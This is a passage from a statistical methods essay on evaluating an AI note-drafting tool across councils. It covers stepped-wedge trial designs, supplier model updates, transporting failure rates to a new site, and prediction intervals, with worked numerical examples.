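Halkiewicz and Alexeev analyse a design almost identical to the council example, with 24 sites, five periods and at most six sites starting in each. If every site is treated by the end, estimating the effect at each exposure time separately has 2.27 times the variance of the standard analysis, so it would need about 54 councils to match the precision the standard analysis gets from 24. If four of the 24 councils wait until after the last quarter, the ratio falls to 1.52 and the number needed to about 36. The best schedule in that case starts six councils in quarter 2, six in quarter 3, two in quarter 4 and six in quarter 5. Making eight councils wait lowers the ratio only to 1.29, so most of the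 gain comes from the first four.

For the councils, these ratios imply a 95% interval for the average effect of roughly ±1.1 points without a wait-list and ±0.9 with one. The standard analysis would give ±0.7, but its estimate might be badly wrong. A wait-list does little to fix this, since having four councils wait raises the standard analysis's radius only from 0.13 to 0.17. The main benefit of a wait-list is that it narrows the interval from the better analysis.

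People object to wait-lists because they withhold something useful, and many teams choose a stepped wedge so that everyone eventually gets it. Here, four councils would wait three months longer than the last group. That delay seems a minor drawback when nobody yet knows whether the tool prevents errors or adds them.

### Two trials reanalysed

Halkiewicz and Alexeev apply their method to two completed trials, neither of which involved AI. In the first, two Melbourne hospitals withdrew weekend allied-health services, such as physiotherapy, from 12 wards in a random order. The data cover 14,834 admissions over seven periods. Under the standard model, the estimated increase in length of stay is about 12%. Estimating each exposure time separately gives an average increase of about 26%. The effect grows from 15% in the first period to 38% in the fifth, so the standard estimate is lower than the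 estimate for any exposure time. The trial's radius was 0.124, and the estimated variation was about five times that. In simulations based on the trial, keeping the service on two to five of the wards until the end would have cut the variance of the better analysis by 30–42%.

However, the effect may have changed with the date instead of with time since withdrawal. A model that lets it vary by calendar time gives an average of about 12%, close to the standard result, and fits the data moderately better. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, reported a much larger advantage for the calendar-time model. Halkiewicz and Alexeev could reproduce that figure only by leaving out the 2,064 admissions of the final period, so it seems to compare models fitted to different data. With 12 wards and no wait-list, the trial cannot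 show whether withdrawing the service lengthened stays by an eighth or a quarter.

The second trial tested a digital system that helps tuberculosis patients in Uganda keep taking their medicine. Its 18 health facilities adopted the system in random order, and its radius was 0.122. In both analyses the system made little difference to treatment success, with odds ratios of 1.04 and 1.01, and a test detected no variation in the effect over exposure time. But the test would have had only a 37% chance of detecting variation three times the radius, which is enough to cut the standard interval's coverage from 95% to 50%. Evaluators who use the standard model whenever such a test finds nothing will often miss variation that makes the model's interval unreliable.

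### Supplier updates

In the ward trial, nobody knows what might have changed with the date, but in a rollout of AI, an obvious candidate is an update to the underlying model. If the supplier replaces that model, every council with the tool gets the new version at the same time, while councils still waiting are unaffected. The period effect applies to all councils equally, so it cannot absorb a change that reaches only some of them. In the statistical model, an update is a change in the tool's effect that depends on calendar time.

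Suppose the tool lowers the error rate by one percentage point, and an update at the start of quarter 4 increases the reduction to two points. Alternatively, suppose there is no update, but the reduction grows to two points in each group's third quarter of use because staff have become better at using the tool. Group A's results would be the same in both cases, but the results for groups B and C would differ. The table shows each group's effect in percentage points, measured against councils still waiting for the tool.

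| Group | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4, after an update | Quarter 4, after staff learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| B | no tool | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | no tool | no tool | −2 | −1 |

To separate the effect of the update from that of learning, evaluators can compare councils with equal experience but different versions. Group C first used the system after the update, while groups A and B had their first quarter of use before it. If C does better in its first quarter relative to its concurrent controls than A and B did relative to theirs, learning cannot explain the difference.

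Whether this works depends on the date of the update:

- **Start of quarter 3.** The design can separate the update from learning, but only group A ever used the old version, and only for one quarter.
- **Start of quarter 4.** This is the best case, with two groups of beginners on the old version, one on the new version and group D still waiting.
- **Start of quarter 5.** All 24 councils get the update at once and none is waiting, so the model cannot distinguish it from a general change in the quality of notes. The model will still report an effect for the fourth quarter of use, but that figure describes the old version, which no council used for that long.

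Even in the best case, the estimate is imprecise. With 200 notes per council per quarter, a rough calculation from the model gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for the update's effect. The study would reliably detect only changes of about two points or more, such as an update that doubled the error rate from 2% to 4%. It would usually miss the one-point improvement in the table.

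The comparison also assumes that nothing else altered the tool's effect on the same date. If a new national assessment form arrived then and the tool filled it in badly, the update would look harmful. If the early councils passed on good advice, later beginners would start from a better position and the update would look helpful. The comparison further assumes that the update matters equally to beginners and experienced users, which may well be false. People who have learned where the old version goes wrong may check the wrong places in the new one. Evaluators can test this a little by comparing groups A and B in their second quarters of use, but not beyond that, because no council reached a third quarter on the old version.

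#### Pinning versions and holding back controls

The simplest remedy is to keep the same version of the tool until the study ends, if the councils can accept that it may be obsolete by then. A wait-list is less restrictive. If four councils are still waiting for the tool in quarter 5, evaluators can compare them with the councils that start that quarter. This lets them measure the effect of the updated tool even when the update arrives at the end of the rollout, although having only four councils for comparison limits the precision of the estimate.

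A better option, if the supplier agrees, is to randomise the update. Half the councils in each group could receive it at once and the other half a quarter later. Evaluators would then compare councils with the same experience in the same quarter, some on the old version and some on the new. They would not need unaided councils or assumptions about learning. If the update came in quarter 5, with 12 councils on each version, the standard error would be about 0.45 points, compared with 0.7. The update is in effect a second intervention, and *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2026) shows that the constant-effect estimate can be biased in such designs too.

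Councils that keep recordings could also run both versions on the same conversations and compare the drafts. This costs little and removes most of the noise, but it measures errors before social workers correct them, and the rollout is meant to test those corrections too. It would still work well as an early warning. All of these options depend on knowing when the supplier changes the model, so a contract that requires notice of each update would help the evaluation more than several hundred extra notes.

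### When nobody randomised the dates

Where public bodies choose their own start dates, evaluators can still use difference-in-differences, but they have to assume that, without the tool, error rates at early and late adopters would have changed by the same amount (the parallel trends assumption). A council might buy the tool after an unusually bad quarter in which 4% of its notes contained errors. If its usual rate is 3%, it would probably have improved by a percentage point anyway, and evaluators would wrongly attribute that improvement to the tool.

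A comparison with no control group is weaker still. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, complain that researchers who deploy machine-learning systems often just compare outcomes before and after launch. They give the hypothetical example of an organisation whose outcomes were already improving. After launch, outcomes are better than before but worse than the earlier trend implied, which suggests that the system did harm. They want evaluators to report, at a minimum, the trend before launch and any change in the people served.

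Such a trend takes several periods to establish. In the council grid, group A has only one quarter before it starts, so nobody could check whether its error rate was already falling. This is another reason to begin reviewing early.

Any two of a council's start date, its exposure time and the calendar date determine the third. Assigning start dates by lottery lets evaluators assume that the groups would respond to the tool in the same way on average, which leaves only the effects of learning and updates to separate. Without randomisation, group C might do better in its first quarter because of an update, or because the tool happens to suit the councils that chose to start then. Steady trends in update effects and group differences could then exactly offset a steady trend in learning, leaving the data unchanged however many notes evaluators collected.

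Lu, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials to Evaluate Health Policies and Interventions*, suggest that evaluators of staggered rollouts first describe the stepped-wedge trial they would have run if they could, under eight headings that include eligibility, treatment, follow-up and the exact effect of interest. Evaluators then set out, under each heading, how the real data fall short of that trial, which will sometimes show that the study isn't worth doing.

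One worked example is a plan to evaluate the lotteries that 20 US states ran in 2021 to encourage vaccination against COVID-19. The prizes varied, so the plan counts a state as treated only if it offered a prize of $100,000 or more. It leaves out the week of the announcement and averages the effect over the next three weeks. The controls are states that have not yet announced an incentive, which avoids the mistake of comparing treated states with others already treated. The evaluation is still valid only if, after adjustment for how many people in each state were already vaccinated or unwilling, vaccination in the treated and control states would have followed parallel trends without the lotteries.

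Two of their requirements are especially useful for AI. One is a minimum definition of treatment, which would settle whether a council counts as having the tool when only a third of its staff have logins. The other is a statement of how the analysis handles changes to the policy after adoption, which for an AI system means supplier updates and local configuration changes.

Anticipation can affect any staggered rollout, randomised or not. Staff who know their start date may change their behaviour beforehand, as *On anticipation effect in stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2026) points out. For example, social workers might put off writing difficult notes until the tool arrives. This would make the quarter before the start look better than it should and the quarter after it look worse. Announcing dates late reduces the problem, but councils need time to train staff.

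### Taking the tool away again

An ordinary stepped wedge shows how people work as they get used to a tool, but not whether their own skills have changed, because nobody stops using it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a "stepped double wedge" to find out. Some participants have assistance throughout, some never have it, some gain it at staggered dates, and some start with it and lose it at staggered dates. The lottery assigns individual decision-makers, such as doctors, to these schedules.

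The design measures four effects in any period. The table illustrates them with invented error rates for social workers in quarter 4: 3.0% for those who have never had the tool, 2.0% for those using it for the first time, 2.4% for those who have always had it, and 3.3% for those who lost it that quarter.

| Effect | Comparison | Result (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First-time users against people who never had it | −1.0 |
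| Habituation | Constant users against first-time users | +0.4 |
| Global | Constant users against people who never had it | −0.6 |
| Skilling | People who just lost it against people who never had it | +0.3 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Here the tool helps, but less once people are used to it, and those who lose it write worse notes than if they had never had it. Reporting only the global effect would hide both problems. Refresher training or a change in how the tool presents drafts might help. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out why habits changed, because blind trust and irritation could produce the same numbers.

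Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. Trials often randomise each decision separately, so that the same person has help with one case and not with the next. The comparison can be biased when people adapt, because using the tool may already have changed how someone writes a note without it.

The double wedge needs many participants. A five-period version has ten schedules, so 24 councils would allow only two or three per schedule, and fewer of them contribute to the estimate of the global effect as the study goes on. Randomising individual social workers would provide enough participants, but the method assumes that one person's decisions do not depend on whether colleagues have the tool, which is doubtful within a single office. Wang and Baiocchi suggest the design for large trials where a pilot has given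 reason to expect changes in behaviour.

They also assume that the algorithm does not change, and their formal results cover tools that recommend a single decision, not ones that draft text. The first assumption matters less than it may seem, because in every period after the first, the design compares first-time users with people who have never had the tool. An update halfway through would show up as a change in the immediate effect from one period to the next, while habituation would still appear as the gap between existing and new users.

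## Carrying a result from tested sites to a new one

A 25th council is deciding whether to buy the note-drafting tool. The tool's failure rate averaged 2% at the 24 tested councils, but the new council holds far more of its interviews through interpreters, so its failure rate may be different. The council wants a better estimate before using the tool on any of its cases. Evaluators can provide one if they assume that the new council resembles the tested ones in certain ways. They can check only some of these assumptions against data.

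### Selection diagrams

Writers on this subject usually list threats, meaning reasons why a result might not hold elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask instead which assumptions would license someone to carry the result over. They start from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They then add a node, S, for whatever differs between the tested sites and the target, and draw an arrow from it to every variable whose causes might work differently there. The result is a selection diagram. A simple one for the councils is:

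S → type of interview → failure ← tool

The arrow from S means the new council can have a different mix of ordinary and interpreted interviews. The missing arrow from S to failure represents the important assumption that an interpreted interview is just as likely to produce a faulty note at the new council as anywhere else.

The transport formula follows in three steps. P stands for probabilities at the tested councils and P* for those at the target. The expression do(tool) means that someone has switched the tool on, as a lottery does, instead of staff choosing whether to use it. The first step splits the target's failures by type of interview, which is only arithmetic:

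P*(failure | do(tool)) = Σ P*(failure | do(tool), type) × P*(type | do(tool))

In the second step, the missing arrow allows evaluators to replace the target's unknown failure rate for each type with the rate from the tested councils. In the third, do(tool) drops out of the last term because the tool doesn't change which interviews need an interpreter. This leaves:

P*(failure | do(tool)) = Σ P(failure | do(tool), type) × P*(type)

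The formula averages the tested councils' failure rates for each type of case, weighted by the target's case mix. Suppose a fifth of interviews at the tested councils use an interpreter, rather than the one in twenty assumed earlier, and half of those at the target do.

| Type of interview | Failure rate with the tool | Share at tested councils | Share at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 80% | 50% |
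| Interpreted | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Overall failure rate | | 2.0% | 3.5% |

The new council should expect an error rate of 3.5%, not 2%. The tool's effect there would be the difference between this rate and the result of the same calculation using the error rates for unaided notes.

The formula can use only features whose values are set before the tool is introduced. The time a social worker spends checking a draft would not qualify, because the tool changes it. To include it, evaluators would need to know how long staff at the target council spend checking drafts with the tool, and the council can't provide that figure because it doesn't have the tool.

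A feature can also mislead if it stands in for the real cause. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results vary with people's language skills, but only because skills reflect age, which nobody recorded. New Yorkers have different skills. If they also differ in age, the results need adjusting, but if they are the same age and learned the language younger, the Los Angeles average applies unchanged and adjusting it would introduce an error. Data on skills, treatment and outcome look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge. The councils could have this problem too. If the new council offers interpreters to everyone whose first language isn't English, including fluent speakers, its interpreted interviews may be easier than those at the tested councils, in which case 3.5% would be too high.

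### When no formula works

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, give the smallest diagram that defeats transport, which they call the "s-bow arc". It has only two variables besides S:

S → failure ← tool, with a second link, tool ↔ failure

The two-headed arrow represents an unrecorded common cause. For example, careful social workers may be keener to use the tool and may also write better notes. If this were the only complication, the target could adopt the randomised result from elsewhere without adjustment. If the arrow from S to failure were the only complication, a target already using the tool could compare its own notes written with and without it. With both, the tested councils' results don't apply to the target, and the target's own comparison is biased. Reviewing more notes would not resolve this, because two different values of the effect would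 fit all the data equally well.

A council that hasn't bought the tool is worse off because it has no notes written with the tool to learn from. If there is an arrow from S to failure, evaluators can't carry a result over to that council unless they can find a recorded feature that accounts for the difference.

Bareinboim and Pearl prove that evaluators can sometimes estimate an effect at a new site by combining parts of the results from two tested sites, even though neither would be enough alone. Suppose that one council has the same microphones as the new site and errors in 10% of its drafts, but its hurried staff miss half of them, so 5% of its final notes contain an error. A second council has poor microphones and errors in 30% of its drafts, but it checks drafts exactly as the new site does and misses only a fifth of the errors, so 6% of its final notes contain one. The new site has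 the first council's microphones and the second's checking, so its rate should be 10% × 20% = 2%, lower than either. This assumes that microphones affect the final note only through errors in the draft, that errors at both councils are equally easy to spot, and that staff add none of their own.

### Transporting a failure rate

Carrying a failure rate to a new site takes less data than carrying an effect, because a failure rate needs no control group. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, worked out the conditions under which a performance measure carries over for models that predict an outcome, such as an illness. Their method covers any measure that averages a score over cases, including a failure rate, which scores each failure 1 and every other case 0.

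From the tested sites, evaluators need the features of each case and whether it failed. From the target they need only the features, for a random sample of cases. The new council could supply these from its existing files. The method then rests on two assumptions:

- **Same outcomes for like cases.** Cases with the same recorded features fail at the same rate at the target as at the tested sites.
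- **Overlap.** Every kind of case that occurs at the target also occurs at the tested sites.

There are two basic ways to calculate the answer. The modelling estimator fits a model of how the failure rate depends on the features, applies it to every sampled case from the target, and averages the predictions. With a single yes-or-no feature, this is the calculation in the table above.

The weighting estimator weights the tested cases so that, as a group, they resemble the target's. Each case's weight is proportional to the odds that a case with its features comes from the target rather than the tested sites. In the example, ordinary interviews get a weight of 50/80 = 0.625 and interpreted ones 50/20 = 2.5. The 12,000 notes written with the tool include 96 failures from ordinary interviews and 144 from interpreted ones, which become 60 and 360 after weighting. The total of 420 is again 3.5%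 of 12,000.

When there are many features, the two estimators can disagree because each relies on a different statistical model. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) combines them into an estimator that converges on the right answer if either model is correct. Reweighting also reduces precision, because half of the answer now depends on the 2,400 interpreted notes. The 95% interval is about 3.0% to 4.0%, twice as wide as the interval for the tested councils' own average.

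None of this requires the AI system to perform well. The result needs adjusting if the system's errors vary with features whose distribution differs between sites. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh call a feature that goes with higher or lower error a "prediction error modifier". Here, the use of an interpreter is one. The age of the person interviewed might not be, in which case a council with older residents needs no adjustment for age.

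The first assumption, that similar cases fail at the same rate everywhere, is harder to accept for a drafting tool than for a prediction model. A fixed prediction model gives the same output for the same inputs at every hospital, so only the link between the inputs and the illness can differ. With a drafting tool, whether a note is faulty also depends on the social worker who checked the draft. The assumption therefore requires that staff check equally well everywhere, or that the recorded features account for the differences.

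The adjustment can be large. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues used half the data from one US screening trial to build a model that predicts lung cancer, and tested it on the other half plus a second trial. They then used 219 people from a national survey to estimate how the model would perform among all US adults who met the first trial's entry criteria. In the survey, 20% had a history of diabetes and 28% of heart disease or a heart attack, compared with about 9% and 13% in the trials.

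| | Trial participants | US adults meeting the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers flagged) | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Specificity (share of cancer-free people not flagged) | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Share of flagged people who have cancer | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Share of unflagged people who are cancer-free | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The model would flag far more people in the general population, with or without cancer. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) explains that people who assume a test keeps its sensitivity and specificity can combine them with the target's disease rate to work out what a positive result means there. The screening example goes against this common shortcut, because sensitivity and specificity changed a great deal while the predictive values in the last two rows barely changed. However, the target figures are predictions, because nobody had outcomes for the survey participants.

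### A language the tested councils lacked

Suppose interpreted interviews at the new council fail at 12%, not 6%, because some are in a language that none of the tested councils encountered. The true failure rate is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 12% = 6.5%, almost double the prediction. The interval of 3.0% to 4.0% does not include this rate because it accounts only for sampling noise.

Whether anyone could have seen the problem coming depends on what the councils recorded. If they recorded the language of each interview, overlap visibly fails. Say that half of the target's interpreted interviews, a quarter of all its cases, are in the new language. Evaluators can then report that the other three-quarters of cases should contribute 2.0 percentage points to the failure rate, and that they know nothing about the rest. The overall rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%. This range is too wide to be much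 use, but it tells the council exactly which notes to check first. (A failure rate of 18% in the new language, with 6% in the others, would give the true figure of 6.5%.)

If the councils recorded only whether an interpreter was present, overlap appears to hold, because the tested councils had plenty of interpreted interviews. But the new language is then an unmeasured difference, so the assumption that like cases fail at the same rate is false, and nothing in the data shows this. Recording fewer features therefore makes overlap appear more likely to hold while making the other assumption less likely to be true.

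Each extra feature recorded also divides the cases into smaller groups, and some groups at the target will have no counterpart at the tested sites. Having many tested sites helps. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues require only that each kind of case occur at one or more of them, so one council with Somali speakers and another with Polish speakers could together cover a target that has both. Evaluators can also narrow the question to the kinds of cases that were tested. The lung-cancer analysis left out people who would not have qualified for the first trial, partly for this reason. Evaluators should avoid using a regression model to fill in results for missing groups, because it will produce a failure rate even for a language absent from its data.

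### How large a hidden difference would matter

Since the target has no outcome data, no test can rule out an unmeasured difference. Evaluators can still calculate how large one would have to be to change the decision. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with an "exponential tilt". For a yes-or-no outcome such as failure, the tilt multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, k, for every kind of case. If r is the failure rate for one kind of case at the tested sites, the rate at the target becomes:

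k × r / (k × r + 1 − r)

The original assumption corresponds to k = 1. The table applies other values to the new council.

| Odds multiplied by | Ordinary interviews | Interpreted interviews | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 8.7% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 16.1% | 9.5% |

If the council would reject any tool with a failure rate above 5%, a multiplier of just under 1.5 would change its decision. That is a modest difference between two organisations, so the council should not rely on the 3.5% figure.

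A multiplier of about 1.95 gives the true rate of 6.5%, but the tilt puts some of the extra failures in ordinary interviews, which in reality still fail at 1%. Evaluators who suspect a particular kind of case can tilt only that kind. Here, multiplying the odds for interpreted interviews alone by about 2.1 gives the correct failure rate for both types.

Deciding which multipliers are plausible is difficult. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh suggest starting from a plausible range for the overall outcome rate at the target and finding the multipliers that produce it. Their example is a model that predicts death within ten years of heart surgery. In the source group 18.6% died, so they considered rates from half to twice that. The model's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between its predicted probabilities and what happened, then ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Predicting a 50% chance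 of death for every patient would score 0.25, so on this evidence the model could be fairly good or worse than that constant prediction.

The new council has no record of the tool's failures, but a short trial could provide one. If reviewers checked 200 notes and found seven failures, the 95% interval for the overall failure rate would run from about 1.4% to 7.1%, which would put the multiplier between roughly 0.4 and 2.2. That range is wide for a fair amount of work, but it excludes the worst row of the table.

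### Leaving out one council at a time

With 24 councils, evaluators can test the prediction method on councils whose results they already know. They set one council aside and estimate the failure rate for each type of interview from the other 23. They weight those rates by the omitted council's case mix to predict its overall failure rate, then compare the prediction with the rate reviewers found there. They repeat this for every council. A pilot in a single council can't provide this check, because setting that council aside leaves no data to predict from.

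The table shows invented results for three councils from group A, each with 800 reviewed notes. The range covers roughly 95% of the results that chance alone would produce if the prediction were right.

| Council left out | Interpreted interviews | Predicted failures | Range from chance | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 12 | 6 to 19 | 11 |
| Second | 20% | 16 | 9 to 24 | 19 |
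| Third | 40% | 24 | 15 to 34 | 41 |

The third council clearly differs from the others in some way that the type of interview doesn't capture. Perhaps its interpreters work by telephone. If so, evaluators can add that feature, see whether the prediction improves, and ask the new council how its own interpreters work. They should not keep adding features until every council fits, because with only 24 councils some feature will eventually fit by chance. The councils in group D have only 200 notes each, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the failure rate.

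Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested two ways of estimating how well an AI model will perform at a new hospital. They used 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the US and Europe, and trained four kinds of model to recognise heart conditions. They treated each source in turn as the new hospital and estimated performance there from the other four, both by splitting the pooled recordings at random and by leaving out whole sources.

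They measured performance by the area under the curve, the probability that a model ranks a recording with a condition above one without it. Random splits overstated performance by 0.04 to 0.18 on average, depending on the model and the way of averaging over conditions, which is a large error on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Leaving out whole sources gave average errors between −0.03 and +0.01. Individual predictions of performance were much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.14, and five sources are too few to estimate even that precisely. Leaving out sources therefore gives a fair idea of how a model will do at a typical new hospital, but it can still be badly wrong about the next one. The models were also retrained each time, whereas the councils would all keep the same tool and re-estimate only its failure rates.

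Adjusting for recorded features often leaves large differences between sites unexplained. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, with a total of 680 studies at 65 sites. They predicted each site's result from each of the others, adjusting for features such as age, gender, education, income and political views. Their prediction intervals missed the actual result too often, even though the laboratories had tried to run the experiments identically. Councils don't try to work identically, and similar predictions in public programmes have been no more reliable.

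Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standard scale, the unmeasured difference between two sites was often no larger than the measured one. Prediction intervals based on this pattern contained the actual result about as often as they should, and were much shorter than worst-case intervals. This suggests trusting a prediction for a new council less the more the council's recorded case mix differs from that of the tested councils. But Jin and colleagues expect the pattern only where differences come from many small, accidental causes, not where, for example, one study recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. A single new language that doubles the failure rate is closer to the second situation.

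Even a perfect score in the rehearsal would not prove that the prediction holds at the target. The failure rate for interpreted interviews could be exactly 6% at all 24 tested councils, and every prediction could succeed, yet the new council's rate could still be 6.5% instead of 3.5%. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues make the same point about their own tests of agreement between studies. Disagreement shows that some assumption is wrong, without showing which, but agreement among the tested sites does not establish that the target is like them. Passing is better evidence when the tested councils are varied and the target would not stand out among them.

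The same check works for effects, but it is much less sensitive. Each council's own effect is estimated as the difference between two error rates, and chance variation in both can hide larger mistakes in the prediction.

### When the sites themselves differ

Besides their cases, the councils differ in ways that apply to every case they handle, such as their staffing, software and rules for checking drafts. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, point out that a site provides only one observation of such a feature, however many cases it handles. Their main example uses trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect on household revenues in Bosnia. The lending conditions require nine terms in the model, but six countries supply only five independent comparisons. Larger trials in the same countries would measure those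 comparisons more precisely but would not add new ones.

Suppose the tool removes 0.3 percentage points of error at councils that have neither good microphones nor protected time for checking, and 1.5 points at councils that have both. The two features together add 1.2 points, but no tested council has only one of them, so the data can't show how much each contributes. A new council with both can expect a reduction of 1.5 points. The data alone can't limit the range of possible effects at a new council with only good microphones, because the microphones might reduce the tool's benefit and the checking time might more than make up for it.

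Boyarsky and colleagues deal with this by adding explicit limits and reporting the range of effects that remains. If neither feature can change the effect by more than one point, the microphones must add between 0.2 and 1.0 points, and the target's effect lies between 0.5 and 1.3 points. They recommend adding such limits one at a time, so readers can see which ones the conclusion depends on. This still assumes that the features' effects add together, apart from any interactions the evaluators include. Interactions use up comparisons quickly, since seven yes-or-no features and all their pairwise interactions make 28 terms, but 24 councils give only 23 comparisons.

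Another approach uses the target's existing data on its work without the tool. *Transfer Estimates for Causal Effects across Heterogeneous Sites* (2023) predicts the effect at a new site from outcomes recorded there before the intervention, although the small number of sites in most studies limits how flexible the prediction can be. *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (Bateni, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) learns a transformation that turns the untreated results at a tested site into those at the target, then applies it to the tested site's treated results to predict the whole spread of outcomes at the target as well as the average.

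For instance, suppose that unaided notes take 50 minutes at a tested council and notes written with the tool take 35. At the target, longer forms add ten minutes to every unaided note. Adding the same ten minutes to notes written with the tool gives a prediction of 45 minutes. Bateni and colleagues need several assumptions to justify this step:

- **A shared transformation.** Whatever makes the target different has to affect work with and without the tool in the same way.
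- **Anchor features.** The sites must share some features that mean the same thing at both, such as a person's age, so that the method can match like with like.
- **Range.** Outcomes with the tool must fall within the range that occurs without it. If the tool produced notes faster than anyone had ever written one, the unaided notes would give no guidance about how to adjust those times.

The first assumption is plausible for differences that affect all work at a site, such as longer forms or better-staffed teams. It is much less plausible when sites use the treatment differently. That is a serious limitation for AI, because two councils may run different configurations, and the difference does not show up in unaided notes. Nobody can verify the shared transformation before the target starts using the tool. The method also needs reviewed unaided notes from the target.

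### Ratios and differences

Evaluators who transport an effect also have to choose a scale for it, absolute or relative. Suppose, as before, that the tool cuts the share of notes with errors from 3% to 2%, a reduction of one percentage point, or one third. The two descriptions are equivalent at the tested councils, but they lead to different predictions where the unaided error rate is different. If 9% of unaided notes at the target contain an error, a one-point reduction gives 8% with the tool, and a one-third reduction gives 6%. If the target's unaided rate is 0.6%, a one-point reduction is impossible because the rate would fall below zero.

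Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022), in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions*, show that both scales can transport only in special cases. The argument takes two lines of algebra. Let a and b be the unaided error rates at the tested sites and the target for the same kind of case. If the ratio r and the difference d both carry over, then:

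a × r = a + d and b × r = b + d

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (a − b) × (r − 1) = 0. So either the unaided rates are equal, and the rates with the tool are equal too, or r is 1 and the tool has no effect.

Many epidemiologists believe that ratios carry over better, but Dahabreh and colleagues see no logical reason for this to hold in general and recommend judging each case separately. Evaluators who use the ratio also need to know the target site's unaided error rate for each kind of case, so that they can multiply each rate by the ratio from the tested sites. *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* (2025) separates the untreated outcome from the ratio, allows either to differ between sites, and compares estimated effects at the target with those at each source site.

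A drafting tool may fit neither scale. Suppose the tool prevents half of the errors that social workers would have made but adds errors of its own to 0.5% of notes. At the tested councils, this produces the fall from 3% to 2%. At a target with an unaided rate of 9%, the tool would reduce the rate to 5%, which is lower than either scale predicts. At a very careful council with an unaided rate of 0.6%, it would raise the rate to 0.8%. One pilot could not reveal this pattern, but 24 councils with different unaided error rates might, if evaluators leave out each council in turn and test which rule best predicts its result.

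## How much sites differ, and how many are needed

Adjusting for case mix doesn't remove unrecorded differences between councils, so a prediction for a 25th council needs a range as well as a single figure. Evaluators can estimate how wide that range should be from the differences among the tested councils.

### Separating true differences from chance

Councils' failure counts would differ by chance even if their true rates were identical, so the spread in the counts has two sources:

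variance of recorded counts = variance from chance + variance from true differences

For batches of 200 notes at a 2% failure rate, chance alone gives a variance of about 3.9 in the number of failures. Suppose that in quarter 5, when all 24 councils have the tool, their failure counts have a variance of 5.3. The excess of 1.4 estimates the true variation between councils. Its square root is about 1.2 failures per 200 notes, or 0.6 percentage points, so most councils' true rates would lie between roughly 1% and 3%.

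This estimate is uncertain, because even if all 24 councils had the same failure rate, chance would produce a variance of 5.3 or more about one time in eight. One quarter's reviews are therefore not enough to show that the councils differ at all.

Analysts usually do this subtraction with a random-effects model, which treats the tested sites as draws from a larger population of sites. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, give the usual form:

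Y<sub>k</sub> ~ N(θ<sub>k</sub>, σ<sub>k</sub>²)

θ<sub>k</sub> ~ N(μ, τ²)

The first line means that the estimate from site k, Y<sub>k</sub>, scatters around that site's true result, θ<sub>k</sub>, because of sampling noise. The second means that the true results scatter around an overall average, μ, with variance τ², called the between-site variance.

Analysts often express a failure rate p in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), because this scale never produces a rate below zero. A rate of 2% is −3.89 in log-odds. When failures are rare, adding 0.3 to the log-odds multiplies the rate by about 1.35, and adding 0.8 more than doubles it.

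### The range for a new council

The commonest 95% prediction interval for a new site is:

μ ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the estimated average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of sites (2.07 for 24). As the number of sites grows, SE shrinks towards zero, but τ does not. The table leaves out SE and is based on an assumed rate of 2% at the middle council.

| Between-site standard deviation, τ (log-odds) | Rate at a council one standard deviation above the middle | Range for a new council |
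|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 1.1% to 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 4.3% | 0.4% to 9.7% |

In the second row, the confidence interval for the middle council's rate would be only about 1.4% to 2.9%. A buyer who took that as the range of likely results would be badly misled. The prediction interval covers only the new council's true rate, and the rate in that council's first 200 notes will vary further by chance.

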